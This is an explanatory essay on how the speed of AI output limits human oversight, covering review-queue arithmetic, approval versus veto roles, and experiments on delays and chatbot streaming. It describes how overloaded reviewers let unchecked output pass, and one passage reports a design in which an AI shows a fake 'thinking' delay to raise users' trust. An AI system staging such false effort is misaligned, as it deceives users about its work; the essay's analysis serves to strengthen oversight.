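# Setting the speed of AI output so that people can oversee its decisions

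## Why a machine's pace limits the person checking it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The person overseeing the system needs time to read an output, understand it and decide whether it is right, and the system's pace largely determines how much time they get.

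Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for moving data across networks that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. He and a small security team read the reports that outsiders send in about possible vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), by May 2026 those reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, or more than one a day. His mailing-list note *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026 lists seven new reports for the week. One proved to be a real vulnerability, but the team still had to read the other six. He adds that most reports now come from people who had help from AI. The reports are longer, more detailed and better than they used to be, and a credible report of that length presumably takes a while to rule out. Stenberg warns that the backlog grows if the team handles reports more slowly than they arrive.

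### Latency, output rate and decision window

The claim that AI has made curl's correspondents faster can mean three things, and only one of these kinds of speed is hurting Stenberg's team.

Latency is the time between a request and the first output a person can see. It hardly matters to the curl team, which needs just as long to read a report whether an AI tool drafted it in ten seconds or ten hours. Latency comes before the review, so it doesn't reduce the time available for it. It may affect the reviewer's state of mind, since someone who has had to wait may have used the time to work out their own answer.

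The output rate is how much a system, or a group of people using such systems, produces per unit of time. This is the source of the curl project's problem. Review time is how long a person needs to understand one output and judge whether it is right. The number of outputs per day multiplied by the review time gives the amount of checking that arrives each day. Forty outputs a day at fifteen minutes each require ten hours of checking, which is too much for one person working an eight-hour day, and changing the latency does not change that total.

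The decision window is the time between the moment a person can first check an output and the moment the output takes effect or loses its use. Each output's window must be at least as long as its review takes. If the window is twenty seconds and a proper check takes three minutes, nobody can finish the check, however few outputs the system produces. Even with a long window, a reviewer can have too many outputs to check. For example, a reviewer may have weeks to check letters due to go out at the end of the month, but still be unable to check them all because there are ten thousand. Designers can lengthen the window with a deliberate delay, a wait that exists only to give people time to think or intervene, but this does not give the reviewer more hours in the day.

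Review time is also longer than reading time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that must review whatever the public submits, divides review time into three parts. The reviewer works out what kind of statement is on the page, because a fact, an inference and a calculation call for different standards, then judges it, and then responds, for example with a reasoned rejection or a software patch. Someone checking a thermometer knows beforehand that the reading will be a temperature, but someone checking a general-purpose language model doesn't know what kind of statement to expect, even if the model is more accurate. Greater accuracy doesn't shorten the response either, because if more outputs deserve acceptance, more of them need follow-up.

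### The arithmetic of a review queue

Naito states the basic constraint that the number of outputs in a period, times the reviewer time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewer time available. This is close to a truism, and it leaves out the fact that problems start well before the limit, as they do in any queue.

Take one reviewer who needs three minutes per item on average. Her review capacity, the number of outputs she can properly check in a given time, is 20 an hour. Items arrive at random. In the simplest queue model the average time an item spends in the system, from its arrival to the end of its review, is

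time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in items per hour and the answer in hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time in system | Average number of items present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 21 | always | no limit | grows by about 1 an hour |

When arrivals rise from 18 to 19 an hour, the work increases by less than 6 percent but the delay doubles, because the reviewer has half as much spare time. At 18 an hour, she is busy for 54 minutes of every hour and has only six minutes left to absorb a cluster of arrivals or a difficult case. At 19, she has only three minutes left. At 21, she falls behind by one item an hour on average, so her backlog grows by about eight items every eight-hour day.

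The model relies on strong assumptions. A single reviewer takes one item at a time and never tires. Items arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and none leaves the queue unreviewed. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The results are long-run averages, so any one morning may look quite different. If AI agents all finished their tasks at the same moment, arrivals would not be independent, and the waits would be longer than the table shows.

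Of these assumptions, the spread of review times deserves a closer look. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the wait before a review begins is the product of three factors:

wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. In the simple model, c² is 1. At 18 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 9 × 1 × 3 = 27 minutes, and adding the three minutes of review gives the 30 minutes in the table. If every item took exactly three minutes to review, c² would be zero and the wait would halve to 13.5 minutes.

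AI assistance may widen the spread of task times. Most drafts need only a quick look, but occasionally an error slips through and takes hours to repair. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but raises c² from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes when people do everything by hand and 42 minutes when they check AI drafts. Using AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, where the manual team is already close to its limit. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than measuring them in an office, but in any queue of this type, a tool can save time on the average task and still lengthen the average wait.

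### Shorter checks

Endless queues are less common than this arithmetic implies, because reviewers usually adapt by checking each item faster. If the same reviewer has to clear 60 items an hour, they can avoid a backlog by giving each item one minute instead of the three it needs.

When output speeds up, a reviewer can miss more errors without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one item in twenty contains an error, a three-minute check catches 90 percent of errors, and a one-minute check catches half. At 20 items an hour, the reviewer meets one error an hour on average, catching 0.9 and missing 0.1. At 60 items an hour, she meets three, catching 1.5 and missing 1.5. She misses fifteen times as many errors, but she also catches more, so an employer who counts catches will conclude that review has improved. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors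 they observe, which are the ones somebody caught.

A reviewer who cuts corners like this need not be lazy or gullible. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, she glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it properly only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a unit of her time, K is the loss from an error that gets through, and κ is her skill at finding errors. A longer queue raises θ, and so the threshold, because every minute she spends on one draft delays all the others. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, the longer checks they require lengthen the queue, and the threshold rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. She then passes drafts that she gives a 30 percent chance of being wrong without examining them properly, even though such drafts are now more common.

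That prediction comes from a model, and the best evidence for something like it comes from an older kind of review that doesn't involve AI. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners at the United States patent office through their careers. Examiners spend about nineteen hours on an application on average, and each promotion up the pay scale cuts their allotted time by roughly 10 to 15 percent. At the highest grade in the comparison, they get about half the time allotted at the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 and accounted for years of experience. They found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to prepare. The share of applications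 they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

The result is fairly persuasive for two reasons. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners were not simply getting better inventions. The extra patents also look weak, because after such promotions fewer of the inventors who won a United States patent also won one in Europe or Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. Examiners who run out of time err toward granting because American law presumes that an application is valid and requires them to grant it unless they can state a reason for refusal. Under the opposite default, a lack of time would lead to mistaken refusals instead.

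Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than one's own judgment or the other evidence would justify. The two are distinct, though writers sometimes treat them as one. The reviewer in the queue model does not overtrust the AI, but she still overrelies on it because she has no time to do otherwise, so a training course on the dangers of trusting machines would not help her. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests, is another cause of overreliance. The aim is what Gaube and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", in which people step in when outputs are wrong and leave the right ones alone.

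More reviewers would help her, though possibly not for long. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. By the same formula, if reports doubled every year, as curl's did between 2025 and 2026, doubling the team would delay it by only one year. Slowing the growth would delay the overload far longer than enlarging the team. It is unclear whether submissions anywhere will keep growing at these rates, and Naito describes the constraint itself as an uncalibrated hypothesis. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI agents, proposes a limit on each person's review load. Above that limit, the system must add latency or pause low-priority agents unless more reviewers are added. According to *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a post on the blog of the software vendor Pinggy,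 the curl project took the blunter step of refusing all security reports from 1 July 2026 and planned to accept them again from 3 August.

### What happens when the person has not answered

When a reviewer is overloaded, either the queue grows or output goes through unchecked. The outcome depends partly on the reviewer's diligence, but more on what the system does before she replies.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its account of human roles on this difference. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, an arrangement the paper calls a gate. She is on the loop if the process finishes by default but she can prevent, change or override the result, which the paper calls a switch. The test is what would have happened if she had done nothing. A mandatory signature is a gate even if the person signs without thinking.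 A manager who could in theory overrule a hiring program has a switch, even if she is senior and people often describe her as "in the loop".

When a person must approve each output before the machine can continue, a slow approver holds the machine to her own pace, and everybody notices the delay.

When a person has a limited time to veto an output, it takes effect unless they do. On a screen, this looks almost the same as asking for their approval, and a well-known scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring levels. With a veto, though, if the time limit is shorter than the review time, or if vetoes queue up, outputs that nobody has read take effect, and no backlog builds up to give warning.

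A person may also watch a running system and intervene when something looks wrong, as an operator does with a fleet of warehouse robots. The system doesn't present individual outputs for her to review, so she has to notice a fault before she can judge it, and she has to do both within the decision window.

Setting limits beforehand means a person does not have to intervene in the short time before a machine acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it. The driver can still adjust the brakes' sensitivity within the legal range and revise the setting with experience. The same car may also ask her to confirm lane changes, and may choose its own route unless she objects, so she has three roles at once.

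An auditor who reviews decisions after they have gone out is too late to stop them and can only influence later ones. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. An AI assistant talked to 159 statistics students, and each tutor read logs and commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the pace tolerable, but the repetition bothered them, and they never became sure that their comments made any difference. Baum and Laux do not count a review as an audit if it takes place before anything goes out, as when an office holds a day's decisions for a check each evening, because the reader can still stop an individual decision.

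Baum and Laux argue against ranking approval as the highest of these roles. A person who clicks "approve" by routine is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing, and they think that someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene may protect people better. Their argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often either arrangement fails. They also concede that the person on the loop has the harder job in one respect, since she must stay alert to a process that runs without her input.

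### Wiener and Bainbridge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised this concern long before present-day AI. He had in mind checkers programs that could beat the people who had written them after ten to twenty hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people can eventually understand any machine they build. But they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is no longer of any use. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react.

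Wiener argues that a stop button does not solve the problem, because people act on feedback. He compares the situation to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand up because no signal tells him where his limbs are. Someone in charge of a very fast machine similarly has a working switch but no information about when to use it. The problem can also arise over longer periods. Wiener imagines a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until its owner is bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsold bottles, before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener concludes that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interrupt, its makers had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He therefore relies on limits set beforehand instead of the switch.

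In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) draws on chemical plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that a person assigned to check a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." Engineers hand a decision to a computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more variables into account and applies more exact criteria. To check its decisions in real time, an operator would have to follow the same rules at the same speed, and if she could do that, there would have been less reason to install the computer. She can instead judge whether the decisions look acceptable, but if the engineers chose a computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, her sense of what looks acceptable is a poor guide.

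The argument is strongest where the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. Some answers can be tested with less work, so Naito leaves such fields out of his account. The argument also depends on the check happening "in real time", because a person given an afternoon can often retrace what a computer decided in a second.

Bainbridge knew that the time available to operators varies. She reports that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person called in suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information. An operator can work out what is happening and shut down a failing plant by hand if it can be left alone for several minutes, but a plant that fails within seconds needs an automatic response. Where no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences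 of failure are unacceptable, she says that nobody should build the plant.

When a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer's help can add to their work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. She says that in such cases the computer must decide by methods and at a rate the operator can follow, even if a faster method would be technically more efficient.

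## Experiments that delay an algorithm's advice

A reviewer who has to wait for a machine's answer may use the time to work out her own. Researchers have tested whether people do this and whether it helps, mostly with short online tasks. They usually set the machine's error rate themselves, so they know which advice is wrong and can count how often people accept it.

To show that a delay improves people's judgment, an experiment has to find that it reduces the number of wrong answers they accept by more than it reduces the number of right ones. Counting only the wrong answers isn't enough, because a delay that made people suspicious of every answer would lower overreliance but also lead them to reject good advice.

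### A slower algorithm

Since before the personal computer, experiments have linked short response times to more satisfied and productive users, and engineers have worked to make software faster. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) questioned whether software should still be made as fast as possible when it helps someone make an important decision. A word processor should respond at once, but someone deciding whether to grant parole might do better with a slower system.

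The experiments tested the idea on simple visual recognition tasks, in which participants made estimates with an algorithm's help. They were run both online and in person, and different participants used algorithms of different speeds. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms answered slowly.

The participants seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, although they apparently improved more at accepting the good than at resisting the bad. A general change in trust cannot explain both halves of the result. If slowness had simply made the algorithms look careful, people would have followed the bad ones more as well, and if it had made them look broken, people would have followed the good ones less.

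Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same studies, reports that the in-person participants said they often used the wait to think about the task, how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate, and how the two methods compared. These accounts fit the participants' behaviour, but they are weak evidence of what caused the change, since anyone who has to explain what they did during a wait will look for a sensible answer.

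### Forced waits and first answers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared a forced wait with other ways of making people think. Earlier studies had found that explaining an AI's recommendations does little to reduce overreliance. Buçinca and her co-authors suspect that people rarely study each explanation and instead act on a general impression of whether the AI is competent. Doctors have a similar problem with snap diagnoses, which they have tried to interrupt with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions.

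The 199 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

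Some participants worked without the AI. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made it harder to accept the suggestion without thinking. In the first, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

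When the AI was wrong about the main ingredient, people went along with it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. The effect is modest (d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation between the averages). People using the forcing designs found the right ingredient in 27 percent of these cases, compared with 8 percent for those using the ordinary designs. But people without any AI found it in 49 percent, so even with the forcing designs, people given wrong advice did much worse than people given none.

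Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them and 56 percent with the ordinary designs. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly slightly less often with the forcing designs, roughly 67 percent of the time against 72 percent. The calculation is rough and the difference could be chance. If it is real, people missed some good advice. Because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, a small loss on the right ones cancelled most of a large gain on the wrong ones. A forcing design would then do more good where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

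The experiment supports forcing in general more strongly than it supports waiting. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so they cannot credit the fall in overreliance to the 30-second wait. A button that people could press at once may have worked just as well, though so few people used each design that the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

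Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were slightly less inclined to use the forcing designs often, but that difference was not significant. The correlations show the dislike more clearly, as the people who liked and trusted their system least did best when it was wrong. This is usually taken to mean that people resent the designs that help them, but some of the correlation may arise because people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

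Most of the dislike came from people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. The forcing designs reduced overreliance in this half of the sample from 77 to 57 percent, but also lowered their ratings for trust and preference. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 percent, but neither that drop nor the change in either rating was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs will widen the gap between the two groups. They suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

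### Deadlines and the order of advice

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) treats an AI's recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. It builds on a theory that adjusting takes time and effort and that people stop when more accuracy no longer seems worth it, so someone in a hurry stops closer to the AI's answer. In the first of two Mechanical Turk experiments, people had different amounts of time for each decision. With more time, they were less anchored to the AI's recommendation and drew more on their own knowledge.

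Extra time to adjust away from the AI's answer helps only if that answer is wrong. Rastogi and colleagues therefore used their first experiment to design a policy that gives people more time for cases where the AI is less confident, and they tested it in their second. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has ten minutes for thirty cases, an average of 20 seconds each. If the AI is unsure about ten of them, she could spend 40 seconds on each of those and 10 seconds on each of the other twenty. The policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, because she would spend the least time on any mistakes the AI makes confidently.

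Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how a deadline changes the best order of advice. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules, and the participant had to choose the medicine that fitted the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent.

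One group saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with either arrangement and puzzles without advice, and a control group never got advice. In each group, some participants had two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but people could take longer.

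In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, with the clocks throughout or without them. Overreliance here means the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people matched in their final answers.

| Arrangement | Score, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score, with clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
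| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without clocks, the three arrangements with advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With clocks, people who saw the advice first took 14 seconds less per puzzle than people who answered first, and they overrelied on the advice more. The two groups still had similar scores, partly because people who copied the AI's lesser mistakes chose an inferior medicine that earned half marks.

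At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 for someone who answers first. Roughly estimated, the person who sees the advice first would earn about 22 points rather than 17, but lose about 8 rather than 5. Which order is better depends on how much harm an untreated patient suffers compared with a badly treated one. Without a deadline there is little tradeoff, since answering first took only three seconds longer.

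The best order also depends on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into those who overrelied more than the median and those who overrelied less. Among the heavier overreliers, answering before seeing the advice raised the score on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent under time pressure. The others did about equally well in either order and were faster with the advice first. Answering first gives people who tend to copy the advice a reason to work on the puzzle before they see it. People who test the advice against the rules are already doing that work, and the AI's explanation saves them time by pointing to an intermediate symptom that they can quickly verify.

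People's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the next ten, so a system could learn which users to slow down. Answers to personality questions, including some on need for cognition, did not significantly predict overreliance. The comparison of hard and easy puzzles was exploratory. Swaroop and colleagues leave building and testing a system that adapts to each user to later work.

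Having less time can also make people rely less on an AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which everyone answered before seeing the advice. People usually relied on it less when they had less time to revise their answers. A likely reason is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have, which is their own if they answered first but may well be the AI's if the advice came first.

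### What people infer from slowness

A delay can also change what people think of the algorithm. For *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In most of them, participants imagined doing a job such as forecasting a company's sales, and read predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm. They learned from a short phrase whether each prediction had come "immediately" or, for example, "after a long pause".

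In the third study, with 486 participants, slow predictions from a colleague got an average accuracy rating of 4.85 on a seven-point scale, while fast ones got 3.34. For the algorithm, slow predictions scored slightly lower than fast ones, at 4.69 against 4.91. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but 81 percent thought forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and 79 percent thought it was easy for an algorithm. The apparent effort improved ratings of the colleague's predictions but not the algorithm's, and Efendić and colleagues speculate that people may have taken the algorithm's slowness for a bug.

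They also ran two smaller studies, of 100 people each, in which they described some predictions as very difficult because little information was available. For these predictions, people rated slow answers as more accurate than fast ones when the ratings for colleagues and algorithms were averaged together.

Slowness also affected choices with money at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's forecasts for English football matches, each of which took either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds to appear. Each person picked three forecasts and earned five pence for every one that came true. They picked fast forecasts 63.5 percent of the time, although the researchers had assigned the speeds at random. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the league than the British participants.

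The two sets of experiments measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Park and colleagues had participants wait, and used algorithms of different quality. Efendić and colleagues' participants only read that an algorithm had been slow, so they could form a bad impression of it without gaining any time to think. The researchers measured how much people trusted a prediction, but they didn't compare good algorithms with bad ones to see whether people trusted the right ones.

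People who wait also form an impression of the machine. If slowness always lowered trust, people should have followed the good algorithms less, but Park and colleagues did not find this. Perhaps the participants thought that visual recognition was hard for a computer. Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of a task that is easy for people and difficult for algorithms. The wait may therefore have raised trust in all the algorithms while also giving people time to notice the bad ones. These two effects would reinforce each other when the advice was good and oppose each other when it was bad, which would explain why people followed bad algorithms only somewhat less. Neither group tested this explanation. Results for chatbots also vary. The student newspaper WSN (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated identical answers as more useful when they came slowly, while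 *Worth the Wait?* (2026) detected no net gain in users' votes from extra waiting.

### Waiting and thinking

A designer can use a timer to make a user wait before she sees the advice or acts on it, but she may not spend that time thinking about the problem. Requiring her to give her own answer first comes closer to making her think, though she can still enter the first thing that occurs to her.

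The time a person spends on advice also doesn't show how well she judges it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared ways of presenting a language model's advice on numerical estimates and on questions from the American law-school admission test. In one version, people had to extract the answer from the model's text. On the estimates, they spent nearly twice as long on this version, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone, as others spent on ordinary advice. Much of the extra time probably went into finding out what the advice was. A disclaimer about relying on the model added little time but improved appropriate reliance the most. Swaroop and colleagues cite a related study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues, in which people spent longer on cases with wrong recommendations but were still less accurate on them.

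*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes two ten-second delays. Users who trust the AI too little see a message that it is thinking before its recommendation appears. The AI does no extra reasoning during this delay, but the apparent effort is meant to raise their trust. Users who trust the AI too much see the recommendation at once but must wait before making a final decision. Because the AI has already answered, this pause gives no impression of effort, and any benefit would probably come from what users do with the time. The first delay deceives users and, if Efendić and colleagues are right, may also backfire on tasks that users consider easy for a computer.

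Buçinca and colleagues combined both effects when they gave people a 30-second wait and told them that the AI was busy with the image. To separate the two, an experimenter could make everyone wait the same amount of time but have half of them count backwards from a thousand. If the people who counted still got better at judging the advice, thinking about the problem during the wait could not be the reason.

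### From online tasks to professional work

These tasks suit experiments because they have known right answers and researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to different delays. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other settings, because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. Professionals may gain more from a wait than someone guessing at the carbohydrate in a meal, because they have more knowledge to draw on. But Swaroop and colleagues point out that experts who have worked hard on their own answer may pay less attention to good advice afterwards.

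The participants also received bad advice far more often than many professionals would. The AI was wrong in 25 percent of cases in Buçinca and colleagues' study, and wrong or second-best in about 40 percent in Swaroop and colleagues'. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, only one delay in a hundred could help a reviewer catch a mistake. She also has good reason to expect the next answer to be right, so she may not use the delays to look for errors.

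Online participants don't have a queue building up while they work. A 30-second delay could leave a reviewer who needs three minutes per item and receives 18 items an hour unable to keep up. If she can do nothing useful while she waits, each item takes 3.5 minutes and her capacity drops from 20 items an hour to about 17. Her backlog then keeps growing unless she shortens her checks, which would defeat the purpose of the delay. If she starts on the problem while she waits and needs less time afterwards, the delay slows her down much less.

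Short experiments also provide little evidence about what happens once a delay becomes routine. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effect of assistance on its first use from the further change that comes with habit. To measure both, they propose trials in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Researchers could test a deliberate delay in the same way.

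Habits can form within a single session. In one of Efendić and colleagues' football studies, the gap in ratings between fast and slow algorithms grew from 0.44 to 0.78 points over twelve predictions. Swaroop and colleagues first ran an experiment with 159 people in which the clocks appeared and disappeared every five minutes. They found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure, apparently because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was gone. A reviewer who waits 30 seconds forty times a day spends 20 minutes waiting, and she may use that time to think through the first few cases but read her email during the rest.

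## How fast a chatbot's answer appears

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually waits for the answer to begin and then watches it appear a few words at a time. The chatbot's operator has some control over how long the wait lasts and how fast the words appear.

A chatbot's latency is the wait before the first word of its answer appears, which engineers call the time to first token. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model produces one token at a time, and most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token to the screen as soon as it is ready. Streaming lets people start reading before the model has finished and interrupt an answer that is going wrong. The streaming rate is the output rate within a single answer.

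An operator cannot stream text faster than its computers generate it, but it can delay the first token or release the rest more slowly. It can also store an answer and show it all at once when someone else asks the same question, which avoids generating it again.

### Reading speed and streaming speed

Take a stream of 25 tokens a second, the rate in one of the experiments below. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, use a ratio of about 0.75 words per token, which gives

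25 tokens × 0.75 words × 60 seconds = 1,125 words a minute.

People read much more slowly than that. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a review that first appeared in 2019, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The stream is therefore nearly five times as fast as the average reader. Nobody can keep up with it and still understand the text properly, since other research Brysbaert cites found a severe loss of understanding above 1,000 words a minute.

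The table applies the same arithmetic to a 300-word answer, which takes the average reader about 76 seconds to read. The rates come from the studies in this section, except for the one in the second row, which matches the average reader's speed.

| Tokens per second | Words per minute | Time for the text to appear | Reading time left after the last word appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 160 | 113 seconds | almost none |
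| 5.3 | 238 | 76 seconds | almost none |
| 13 | 600 | 30 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 25 | 1,125 | 16 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 60 | 2,700 | 7 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 133 | 6,000 | 3 seconds | 73 seconds |

Below about five tokens a second, someone who reads every word has to wait for the text. Above that, a faster stream hardly helps her, because she still needs 76 seconds to read the answer. It doesn't hurry her either, since the text stays on the screen. But a fast stream does let a reader skip to the end or copy the answer without reading it.

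### Waiting for the first word

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) varied only the wait before the first word. This is apparently the experiment that the student newspaper WSN reported. The participants were 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Some did three creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling a gap in an article. Others did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Participants could send the chatbot as many prompts as they liked.

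The researchers randomly assigned each participant a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds and used that same delay before all of the participant's answers. The screen showed only a pulsing cursor during the delay, and the text then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone. GPT-4o wrote a new answer to each prompt, so the answers varied, but their quality should not have depended on the delay because the assignment was random.

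On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, while the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The usefulness result could easily be chance, because it was one of seven ratings and its p-value was 0.028. The other five ratings, including trust, did not change significantly with the delay. All these scores are high and the differences are small.

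Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 percent longer than intended, so a lag of half a second was enough to remove someone from the 2-second group but not from the 20-second group.

People's logged behavior did not change significantly with the delay. They sent about six prompts over the three creative tasks and five over the three advice tasks, and they copied text from the answers about equally often at every delay.

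Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example by planning the next prompt or rereading the instructions. In Park's experiments on visual estimates, by contrast, people often said that they had thought about the task while they waited, possibly because someone estimating a quantity can keep working on it during the wait, while someone who has asked a chatbot for a slogan has handed the work over. Tan and colleagues also asked how the delay had affected people's use and opinion of the chatbot, not what they had done during it, so some participants may have thought about the task without mentioning it. Even so, the wait seems to have changed what people thought of the answers without making many of them think harder about the task.

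### An answer that appears all at once

Operators can also turn off streaming. *Worth the Wait?* studied what happened when compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, did this by accident. On the site, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer or call them equal. Sites like this use the votes to rank models.

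To save money, compar:IA began storing answers in March 2026. When a visitor's opening prompt matched one that the same model had recently answered, the platform randomly chose whether to ask the model for a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, with brief pauses between pieces of text, but a server fault shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

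The random draw makes it possible to attribute the difference in votes to the replay. Without it, replayed answers would have come mostly from popular questions and certain models, and visitors might have disliked them for those reasons. When the same model answers the same prompt and chance decides how the answer appears, the two groups of answers should be alike in everything else. The researchers found that the visitors' experience, the time of day and the length of the answers hardly differed between the groups.

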